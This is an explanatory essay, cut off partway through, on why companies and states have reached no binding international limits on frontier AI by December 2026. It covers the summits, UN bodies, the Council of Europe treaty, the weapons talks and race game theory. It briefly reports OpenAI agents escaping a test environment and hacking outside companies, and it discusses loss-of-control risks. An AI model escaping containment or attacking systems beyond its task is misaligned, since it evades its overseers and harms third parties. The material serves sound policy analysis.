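# Coordination on advanced AI among companies and states without a binding international agreement

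## What was hoped for, and what exists in December 2026

A few companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They are called frontier developers, or labs. Since 2023 many governments, researchers and heads of labs have hoped that states would agree on limits to what the labs may develop, roughly as states once agreed on limits to nuclear weapons. They fear that criminals or hostile states will misuse the models, and that developers will lose control of them. As of December 2026, no such agreement exists. Instead, there are promises among companies, a voluntary accord between six firms and the US president, a line on which the US and Chinese governments are to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and several groups of states with rather different aims.

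### The forms the hope took

The most demanding version is a treaty that limits AI development itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers a draft. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could lead to human extinction. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, possibly for decades, while people kept using today's safe applications. Scale is usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Because the parties would not trust each other, they would need verification, meaning ways to check that the others are keeping their promises.

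Others would start with an institution. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna inspects civil nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. In February 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a summit in New Delhi that the world "urgently" needs something like it for AI. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, an essay published the following month, shares the aim but warns against waiting through the "decade-long ratification arc" that produced the IAEA. It proposes that governments first agree to notify each other of AI harms within 24 to 48 hours, which they could arrange in months. The IAEA arguably took less than a decade, since President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953 and its statute took effect in July 1957. One gets to ten years only by counting from the failed American plan of 1946, though even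 three and a half years is a long time in AI.

A pause means stopping the development of more capable models for a period. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked for a six-month pause in an open letter in March 2023. Dario Amodei, who runs the lab Anthropic, thinks the idea made little sense then. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any real extent, so safety researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. By September 2026 he wanted pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. He had changed his mind because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and because of an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside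 companies. His plan relies on embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. He still rejects a pause, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Anthropic competes at the frontier, so any rule he recommends would apply to his own company too.

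People often confuse pausing with pacing, and some well-known appeals ask for neither. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, but leaves open when they should be used.

Common testing before release is the least demanding option for the labs. They could train what they liked, but would have to test each finished model for dangerous abilities before releasing it to the public. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, identifies this as the strongest point of agreement between the two powers. But such testing would not cover models that a lab uses only for its own research, which is where recursive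 self-improvement would happen.

### What exists

International law places no binding limit on the development of advanced AI, though it does address AI in other ways. The Council of Europe, the continent's human-rights organisation, has a treaty that commits its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit how capable AI systems can be. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, lists the treaty among current efforts. The European Union's AI Act is also binding, but it covers only the EU's own market. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU has just deferred the act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

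The United Nations has two new bodies, a Global Dialogue open to all 193 member states and a 40-member scientific panel whose co-chairs chose to make no policy recommendations. In Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials present as a platform for cooperation on innovation. None of these initiatives restricts what a lab may train. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study written in March for the London institute Chatham House, found that most efforts stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint. That finding still holds after a busy autumn.

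### Four kinds of arrangement

Arrangements differ most in what happens to a party that breaks its word.

A treaty is binding under international law. Once a government has signed it and, in most cases, the legislature has approved it (in the United States, two thirds of the Senate), a breach gives the other parties a legal claim. No police force enforces that claim, and arms treaties commonly let a party withdraw at a few months' notice, so treaties also depend on the parties continuing to want them. A treaty does set out exact terms, sometimes provides for inspectors, and obliges each state to pass laws that bind its own companies.

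A political commitment is a public promise that is not legally binding. A party that breaks it loses reputation, and perhaps whatever the other side promised in return. The accord that President Trump and the companies signed on 29 September 2026 is a political commitment. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary text on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) calls it "morally binding", which means it has no legal force. The US–China incident channel, an agreed line by which the two governments warn each other of serious AI incidents, is also a political commitment. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported it on 26 September, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington. The Chinese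 side published the results of that visit under the title *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and foreign ministries do not use the word "understandings" for treaties.

Technical cooperation means that engineers and officials share methods, test results or access to models. It requires no restraint, and anyone can stop; participants continue because they find it useful. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for instance, has agreements with five American companies to evaluate models before deployment. Exchanges between the US and China are more limited. In March 2026, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare their countries' rules for frontier AI. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* does not call such meetings governance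 cooperation "in any policy sense".

Under tacit restraint, each side holds back without a written agreement for as long as it sees the other doing so. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union refrained from nuclear tests without a treaty from late 1958 until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the restraint collapsed. There have been single acts in AI that could start something similar, but only if a rival responds in kind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

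### Who would have to agree

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. All five signed the September accord, and the chipmaker Nvidia was the sixth signatory (Martinez, 2026, *Donald Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' Agreement With Awkward Misspelling*). The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, which have released many open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The American companies have a lead in capability. A lead here means the number of months by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. The UN panel also put the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75%, against 15% for China.

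The US government does not want global controls, as The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported in September. At home it prefers voluntary schemes. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, but they do not need a licence. The government is much stricter about hardware, where it relies on export controls, which legally restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. An order of 29 September, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), made Super Intelligence, or SI, the official American name for AI in general. The lowercase single word, superintelligence, still means AI far beyond human ability.

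China's government is open to international oversight within the UN. It is less clear whom a foreign negotiator should talk to. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts eight Chinese state and military bodies with a stake in AI, from the internet regulator to the army, but identifies no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. In the United States, too, no institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions. It is therefore hard to say at present who would carry out a promise made by either government.

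Every other state has to bargain without a leading lab of its own. Some want controls. On 21 September 2026 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which asks for mandatory testing before deployment and asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The group included Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not Britain, France, Japan, India, or the United States and China, whose labs the text is about. Many poorer states care more about getting access to the technology. In the consultations before the UN dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. None of these states can stop a training run in California or Hangzhou, though a few have something the labs need, such as the Netherlands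 with its chipmaking machines.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks

Nuclear treaties could directly bind the governments that had the weapons, but private firms build frontier AI. In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could reportedly find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and the company decided on its own not to release it widely. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that no regulator could have required this decision and no government could have prevented a wide release. The second claim may no longer hold. By 1 July Kerry was writing about a Trump administration embargo on Anthropic's latest models, which suggests that Washington can find a way to intervene when it wants to. Still, a state that signs an AI treaty makes a promise on behalf of companies that understand the models better than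 it does, and it would need domestic law to keep that promise.

Civil and military users also share the same models. Nuclear technology has both kinds of use too, but inspectors can check which one a plant is enriching uranium for, because power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to 3–5% and weapons take around 90%. A model that finds holes in a bank's software so that the bank can fix them will also find holes in an enemy's software, with no further processing. Limiting the military capability therefore limits the commercial product too. The US government is also pulling civil and military use closer together. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products.

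AI models can also be copied. A model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are a file, so unlike plutonium, they can be given away or taken without the owner losing them. Once a lab publishes an open-weight model, nobody can recall it. Closed models leak through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In a memorandum discussed by scholars at Fudan University, the White House alleges "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" of this kind against American labs, mainly from China. That is one side's accusation, but labs take the problem seriously. Willison (2026) quotes Amodei calling for a crackdown on distillation while denying that Anthropic ever wanted a ban on open weights.

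Chips are physical objects that, unlike software, can't be easily copied, which is why so many proposals focus on measuring computing power. The GCSP article suggests that an agreement could cover models trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations or more, if they also show capabilities well beyond the prior state of the art. Unlike the fixed levels used for uranium enrichment, this threshold would need regular revision, because a lab can get the same capability from fewer operations as algorithms improve.

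### Main events, 2023 to December 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter asking for a six-month pause.
- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and another company make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park.
- May 2024: US and Chinese officials discuss AI in Geneva, with delegations that Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch.
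- September 2024: The Council of Europe opens its AI treaty for signature.
- July 2025: China's premier, Li Qiang, proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization.
- August 2025: The UN General Assembly creates the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.
- November 2025: Scher and colleagues publish their draft treaty.
- December 2025: The United States launches Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths.
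- February 2026: Altman calls for an IAEA-like body at the New Delhi summit.
- April 2026: Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from general release.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs the order on voluntary access to models before release.
- 6–7 July 2026: The UN's Global Dialogue holds its first session, in Geneva.
- 17–20 July 2026: Shanghai hosts the conference at which 29 countries sign the agreement to establish China's proposed organisation.
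- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies.
- 28 July 2026: Employees of frontier companies publish their statement on pacing.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes his three-step plan for pacing.
- 21 September 2026: Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission call for control of frontier models.
- 26 September 2026: News breaks that the United States and China will set up an AI incident channel.
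- 29 September 2026: Trump and six companies sign the voluntary accord.
- 15 November 2026: EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) relays news of a nine-government effort to protect AI supply networks from China-related risks.
- 21 November 2026: UN talks on autonomous weapons end in more talks and no firm commitment, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.
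- 30 November 2026: Amodei outlines US legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

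## Why summits and the United Nations produced no binding limits

Governments have discussed advanced AI at four large summits since 2023, and they have had two UN bodies for the purpose since 2025. None of the texts from these meetings contains a binding limit, including those that some governments refused to sign, so the disputes that made the news were not over binding limits. The Council of Europe's treaty is binding in form but not yet in force.

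### Four summits

Britain hosted the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to discuss the most capable AI models and the harm they could do. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. They agreed that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and agreed to study the risks together, develop policies at home and meet again. Each government remained free to decide its own policies. Britain also commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to produce a scientific review, which became the International AI Safety Report. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with several labs that states should help test new models before release.

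The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closer to setting a limit than any other summit. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would identify the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, for example when it could help a terrorist group obtain biological weapons or could evade human oversight. These thresholds would not restrict anyone by themselves, but any limit would need them. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for their own models.

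The thresholds do not appear in the final statement of the February 2025 Paris summit, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with its list of signatories. The first of the statement's six priorities is wider access to AI, and "safe" is one of seven adjectives in the second. A short paragraph on trust and safety commends the earlier summits, notes the voluntary commitments that resulted from them and then addresses the integrity of information. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that EU officials had submitted the text for approval as a non-binding instrument a week before the summit.

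Fifty-eight countries signed the Paris statement, including China, France and India. The United States and Britain did not, as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that too much regulation could kill the industry. Britain had almost the opposite reasons. Its government found the text vague about global governance and said it did too little to address national security. The statement contained very little about safety, so the US refusal to sign was not the rejection of AI safety that people sometimes describe.

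A year later, the United States signed the New Delhi Declaration at the AI Impact Summit of February 2026, the first summit in the series held in the developing world. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported the summit together with a "$200 billion boost" for India. Eighty-six countries had endorsed the declaration when it came out, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, including Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, plus the EU and a UN fund for agricultural development.

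The text's wording explains why they could all agree to it. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". The signatories mostly "take note of" schemes for sharing computing resources, retraining workers or saving energy, which in UN usage means that they neither approve nor disapprove of them.

### Two new bodies at the United Nations

UN diplomats worked more slowly but created more permanent institutions. Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory body on AI in 2023, and a year later it recommended an independent scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. It considered an agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but left that for later in case the risks grew. Member states endorsed the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly created them in August 2025 (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance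 for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Their remit excludes military AI.

The panel's 40 members serve for three years. They are to publish an annual report summarising existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, a notice from UNRIC, the UN's information centre in Brussels. The United States objected even to this. It asked for a recorded vote on the appointments in February 2026 and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American diplomat Lauren Lovelace called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate", Newsday reported. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the developing countries, regretted that there had been a vote at all, according to the United Nations.

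The defeat had no practical consequences for the United States, because the panel cannot inspect labs or demand data from them, and the General Assembly cannot make states limit AI, however large the majority.

The Global Dialogue is weaker still. It meets for two days a year alongside another event, receives no new money from the regular UN budget, and is described by Camelli and de Mooij as a "non-negotiating format". Its first session took place in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum in which all 193 member states took part, but *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026), from the civil-society project CADE, reports delegations from 163 countries. More than 60 ministers attended. The two co-chairs produced a summary, which nobody had to sign. Its recurring themes include the gap between countries with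 AI and those without, the protection of children, and the need for more cooperation.

Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to produce a roadmap with annexes that governments could negotiate, beginning with a common framework for testing frontier models. Governments don't negotiate at the Dialogue, so member states would first have to change its mandate or negotiate the annexes elsewhere. The Dialogue's next session is in May 2027.

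### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe's convention is the only text from these years written to be binding, but it does not yet bind anyone. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay from outside Europe. China was not among them.

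Only the EU had ratified the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member of the Council, so at least three of the other four must come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or Britain. The convention enters into force more than three months after the fifth ratification. Even if four more parties ratified in December 2026, it would not apply before April 2027.

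Once the convention applies, parties will have to offer legal remedies to people whose rights an AI system has violated, manage risks, and consider whether some uses warrant a ban or moratorium. These duties fall first on public authorities. For private companies, each party may apply the convention's rules or take other measures it considers appropriate. Norway has chosen to apply the rules, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU relies on its AI Act.

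The convention also excludes national defence and, with narrow exceptions, research and development on systems not yet available for use. A lab could therefore train a model of any size without being covered by it. If every signatory ratified the convention, it would do a good deal to help people whom an algorithm had wrongly refused a benefit, but it would not slow the development of frontier AI.

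### Which explanations fit the record

Wilkinson and colleagues name four barriers to a global agreement: the rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions, companies with far more money and knowledge than their regulators, and a decline in shared facts and values. They doubt that anything short of a crisis will remove these barriers. Other explanations are the summits' shift from safety to economic opportunity and US policy since President Trump returned to office in January 2025. These causes began at different times, so each can be checked against the dates.

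US policy hardened in 2025. That September, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the government withheld its support from the second International AI Safety Report, although it had backed the first. The second report recommends no policies, so supporting it would not have obliged the United States to do anything.

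But President Biden's government had signed at both Bletchley and Seoul, and no limits followed. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that Biden's executive order of October 2023 placed only minimal binding constraints on model development. Nothing in Washington prevents Britain, Japan or Norway from ratifying the Council of Europe's convention. The change of president cannot explain the earlier lack of a treaty, though it probably helped to end the work on thresholds.

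Rivalry with China began earlier and is consistent with the whole period. Wilkinson and colleagues see no reason for Washington to bind its own companies by treaty, since it could pass domestic rules at any time. They argue that China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Both governments signed the texts at Bletchley and New Delhi, which required almost nothing of them. The claim about China is still a prediction, because none of the summit texts proposed such checks. China's signature in Paris and its vote for the UN panel are equally poor evidence that it would accept them, since neither required it to give anything up.

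The summits' names reflect a turn towards economic opportunity. Bletchley was the AI Safety Summit, Paris the AI Action Summit and New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. Most of the shift was already present in the Paris text, although *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) places the decisive shift in New Delhi. The shift happened partly because the list of signatories grew from 28 countries to 90, which gave more governments without an AI computing hub a say in the text. Such governments have more to gain from access to AI than from limits on it. More than 150 countries have no hub, according to International Telecommunication Union figures cited by Camelli and de Mooij. Another reason was that the hosts were looking for investors.

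This explains fairly well why nobody followed up on the Seoul thresholds, but not why the Bletchley summit, which had safety in its title and few invitees, produced no limits.

Europe also changed course. The EU hoped that other countries would copy its AI Act, as they had copied some of its earlier rules, but Wilkinson and colleagues find that this has yet to happen. EU governments were among the most willing to regulate, but France and Germany worried about competitiveness and wanted to protect their own companies. They had lobbied successfully for weaker requirements on large general-purpose models.

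Governments depend heavily on companies for what they know about AI. Wilkinson and colleagues compared the €1 billion that the EU allotted to its AI Act with estimates that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because most of that money buys data centres, and a regulator needs far fewer of them. Limited access is a more serious problem. Regulators mostly rely on what developers report about themselves or agree to show, and they cannot force wholesale disclosure of training data or safety tests. Ministers who cannot measure a dangerous capability will struggle to set a threshold for it, so this barrier is directly relevant to what happened to the Seoul plan. Yet knowing more did not make the United States and Britain readier to commit themselves. They were the first to set up public institutes for testing frontier models, and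 they were also the two that declined to sign in Paris.

Disagreement about the size of the risks is harder to assess. At Bletchley, governments agreed in one sentence that catastrophe was possible, but they did not have to agree on how likely it was or how much growth they would give up to avoid it. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this disagreement to a wider loss of trust in media, government and science, but their evidence concerns the public more than treaty negotiators.

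Governments' expectations about AI seem to matter more. The economist Daron Acemoglu, cited as the conservative end of the range, estimates that AI will raise total productivity by about 0.5% over ten years. A government that believes him will see little need for a treaty, while one that expects AI to decide the balance of power will see the need but may be even less willing to be the one that slows down.

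In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues described AI as still a peripheral concern for decision-makers, though they expected that to change within two years. About six months later, the 20 leaders called for mandatory testing, but agreement about the danger has grown mainly among governments that have no leading lab to restrain.

The remaining explanation is that international institutions are weak. The UN cannot override its members on technology, spending cuts have reduced what it can do, and the United States has withdrawn from several international bodies, including the World Health Organization. Where the UN works by consensus, its texts tend to include only what the least willing member will accept. A stronger forum might help, and the talks on autonomous weapons offer some evidence of how much.

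### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can identify and attack targets with little or no human involvement. States decided in 2013 to discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts incendiary weapons and bans blinding lasers. Several obstacles that AI summits face are smaller in these talks. The convention's members can add binding protocols to it. Armed forces buy and command the weapons, so governments control them far more directly than they control a commercial lab. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries want legally binding rules, as do the UN secretary-general, the pope and the Red Cross.

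Before the members met in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Some formal meetings had to be cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Diplomats spent hours of the last night on a handful of words, and the talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

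The members had agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement, while Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained to ABC News that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year". Both descriptions are fair, because the members set a deadline but did not decide whether the accord would be binding.

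A major power can avoid an obligation it does not want under either consensus or majority voting. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can stop a text. The General Assembly decides by majority, and its other members outvoted the United States on the scientific panel, but the panel they got has no powers. The weapons talks therefore support the view that the major powers' unwillingness matters more than the design of the forum. They fit less well with an account based on US–China rivalry alone, because the most stubborn objector in Geneva was Russia, and the United States was on the same side.

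Some observers and former military officials now suggest negotiating outside the UN framework. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and got strong treaties, but without the United States, Russia or China. Those treaties were still worth having because many of the countries that joined had stockpiles to destroy, although several of Russia's neighbours have since left the landmine treaty. The same route looks much less promising for frontier AI, because a treaty without the United States and China would bind many countries that have almost nothing to restrict.

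### Whether a treaty would have come too early

Sceptics have a good case against a binding treaty in 2023. Negotiators would probably have had to define dangerous models by their training compute, because they had no better measure, and better algorithms would since have made their threshold obsolete. Amodei's view that safety researchers would have had little to study in 2023 also supports the sceptics. Even in 2024, the UN's own advisers chose not to propose an agency.

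A treaty could also do harm. It might prevent countries without advanced AI from ever catching up. It might slow the governments that keep their word while others train models in secret. And if Vance is right about regulation, people would miss out on benefits without ever knowing it.

Supporters of an agreement reply that it need not fix its limits permanently. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, the parties can vote to speed up the phase-out of chemicals the treaty already covers, without a new round of ratifications. The annexes that Camelli and de Mooij propose would similarly separate the framework from its details. They argue that diplomacy on climate, migration and health advanced only when states brought scattered initiatives into a single framework. Climate is a less encouraging example, since emissions kept rising for decades after the framework convention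 of 1992. The ozone treaty worked, but it covered a small group of chemicals for which industry soon found substitutes, and there is no substitute for a more capable AI model.

Their stronger reply is that waiting is also risky. Activists told ABC News that forces in some conflict zones have already used armed drones that can strike targets independently. A government that relies on such a weapon is harder to persuade to forgo it than one that has never had it. The same presumably holds for frontier AI. Its customers, investors and military users would all object to a limit now, and there were far fewer of them in 2023. The worry about secret training is serious, but it applies to a treaty without verification. Whether anyone could verify an AI treaty is still an unsettled technical question.

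The argument from timing has weakened. Models can now do things that the ministers at Bletchley had to imagine, and Amodei has come to support pacing. But the US government never relied mainly on that argument, and more capable models would not resolve its other objections. Lovelace said the UN was exceeding its mandate, and Kratsios rejected central control by any international body.

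## The incentives to race and the conditions for restraint

A government can refuse every binding limit on AI without wanting a race. Two labs or two states may each prefer that everyone slow down and still speed up, because neither controls what the other does. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, has two standard models of this situation. Restraint requires a penalty for cheating in the prisoner's dilemma, but only enough confidence in the other side in the assurance game.

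### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two parties each decide whether to race or hold back without seeing the other's choice. Racing alone is worth 5 to the racer, joint restraint is worth 3 to each, a joint race is worth 1 to each, and holding back alone is worth 0. Racing yields 5 instead of 3 if the other party holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other party races. Game theorists call racing a dominant strategy here because it is the better choice in either case. Both parties therefore end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Trust does not help, because a party gains the most from racing when it feels certain that its rival will hold back.

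Repetition can help sustain restraint if the parties face the same choice with each new generation of models. Suppose both hold back until the other side races, then race for good. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight a party gives to the next round relative to the present one. It is low if the party is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Keeping the agreement forever is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w). Breaking it is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Keeping it is at least as good when w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

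This assumes each side notices cheating after one round. If detection takes k rounds, the cheater collects 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes wᵏ ≥ 0.5. With a delay of two rounds, w has to be at least 0.71, and with three rounds at least 0.79. Verification helps partly by shortening that delay.

Restraint also breaks down if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both sides race in it. That removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start. Competition over advanced AI might have a last round, if the winner became powerful enough to make all later rounds irrelevant. With these payoffs, a party will race, however patient it is, if it puts the chance that the current round is the last above one half.

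### The assurance game

Now suppose that joint restraint is worth 4 to each party, racing alone 3, a joint race 2 and holding back alone 0. Racing alone is worth less than before, perhaps because the winner might lose control of what it built. Holding back is now the better choice if the other party holds back, but racing is still better if the other party races. Joint restraint and a joint race are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each party expects the other to do.

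Let p be one party's estimate of the chance that the other will hold back. Holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). A party therefore holds back only if p is at least 2/3. One that puts the chance at 60% will race, even though it would most prefer that both hold back.

Promises alone should not raise p by much. A party that secretly plans to race gets 3 if the other side holds back and only 2 if the other side races, so it too has a reason to promise restraint. Actions that would set back a party planning to race are better evidence, and so is access that lets the other side check what the party is doing.

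### Which game AI resembles

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong description of the choice between racing and restraint. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. They start from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume: 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone. They lower the value of a joint race to 1 because a race leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability and gives states a motive for preventive war. They lower the value of racing alone to 3 because a small lead may not let the winner dominate anyone, and because rivals can steal a model's weights or sabotage the project.

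They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only of strict dominance. With their final numbers, a party facing restraint gets 3 whatever it does, and a party facing a race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so any doubt that the other side will hold back makes racing the better choice. Their case requires joint restraint to be worth more than 3, and they do argue that cooperation brings benefits of its own. If those benefits added 1, this would be an assurance game in which a party holds back once p, the probability that the other side holds back, reaches one half. They attach meaning only to the order of the payoffs, so none of these thresholds is an estimate.

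They also mention that extinction might be worse than an adversary's victory, which would change the game again. If a joint race were worth less than holding back alone, a sensible party would hold back even against a racer. But where racing alone is still the best outcome, each side has a reason to commit to racing before the other does, so that the other gives way.

The evidence on whether companies and states are actually racing is mixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in July 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, since governments invested little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between labs and countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. They cite a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no support in Chinese rhetoric or investment for the idea that China was racing to AGI. Chinese developers were still publishing strong open-weight models in late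 2026, which would be odd if China believed the winner would take everything. But a developer that is behind may also publish its models to win users. American official language, by contrast, suggests a race. The US AI Action Plan of 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, and a congressional commission had already recommended an AGI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

Lab employees' and executives' calls for pacing fit an assurance game, but people in a prisoner's dilemma would also want their rivals to slow down. OpenAI's decision to stop training after its agents escaped is better evidence of an assurance game because the company gave something up, although a company has its own reasons to stop after a security failure.

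Leaders' beliefs about the payoffs may matter more than the true payoffs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable. Such officials would believe they were in a prisoner's dilemma, even if they were wrong about the danger. One side led by such officials is enough to undermine restraint in an assurance game, because the other side has to plan for a rival that will race regardless. The assurance game probably describes developers who take loss of control seriously, but it is a much less safe assumption about the US and Chinese governments.

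### A model of corner-cutting

In both games, restraint is a yes-or-no choice, but a lab decides how much care to take, and more care takes more time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams making that decision at once.

In one model of a race to build powerful AI, each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that the AI works equals the winner's safety level. If it fails, the result is a disaster and every team gets 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.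 When μ is high, capability affects who wins more than cutting corners on safety does.

In the model, teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. But it also adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when the safety level is μ/(en), capped at 1. Below that cap, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level.

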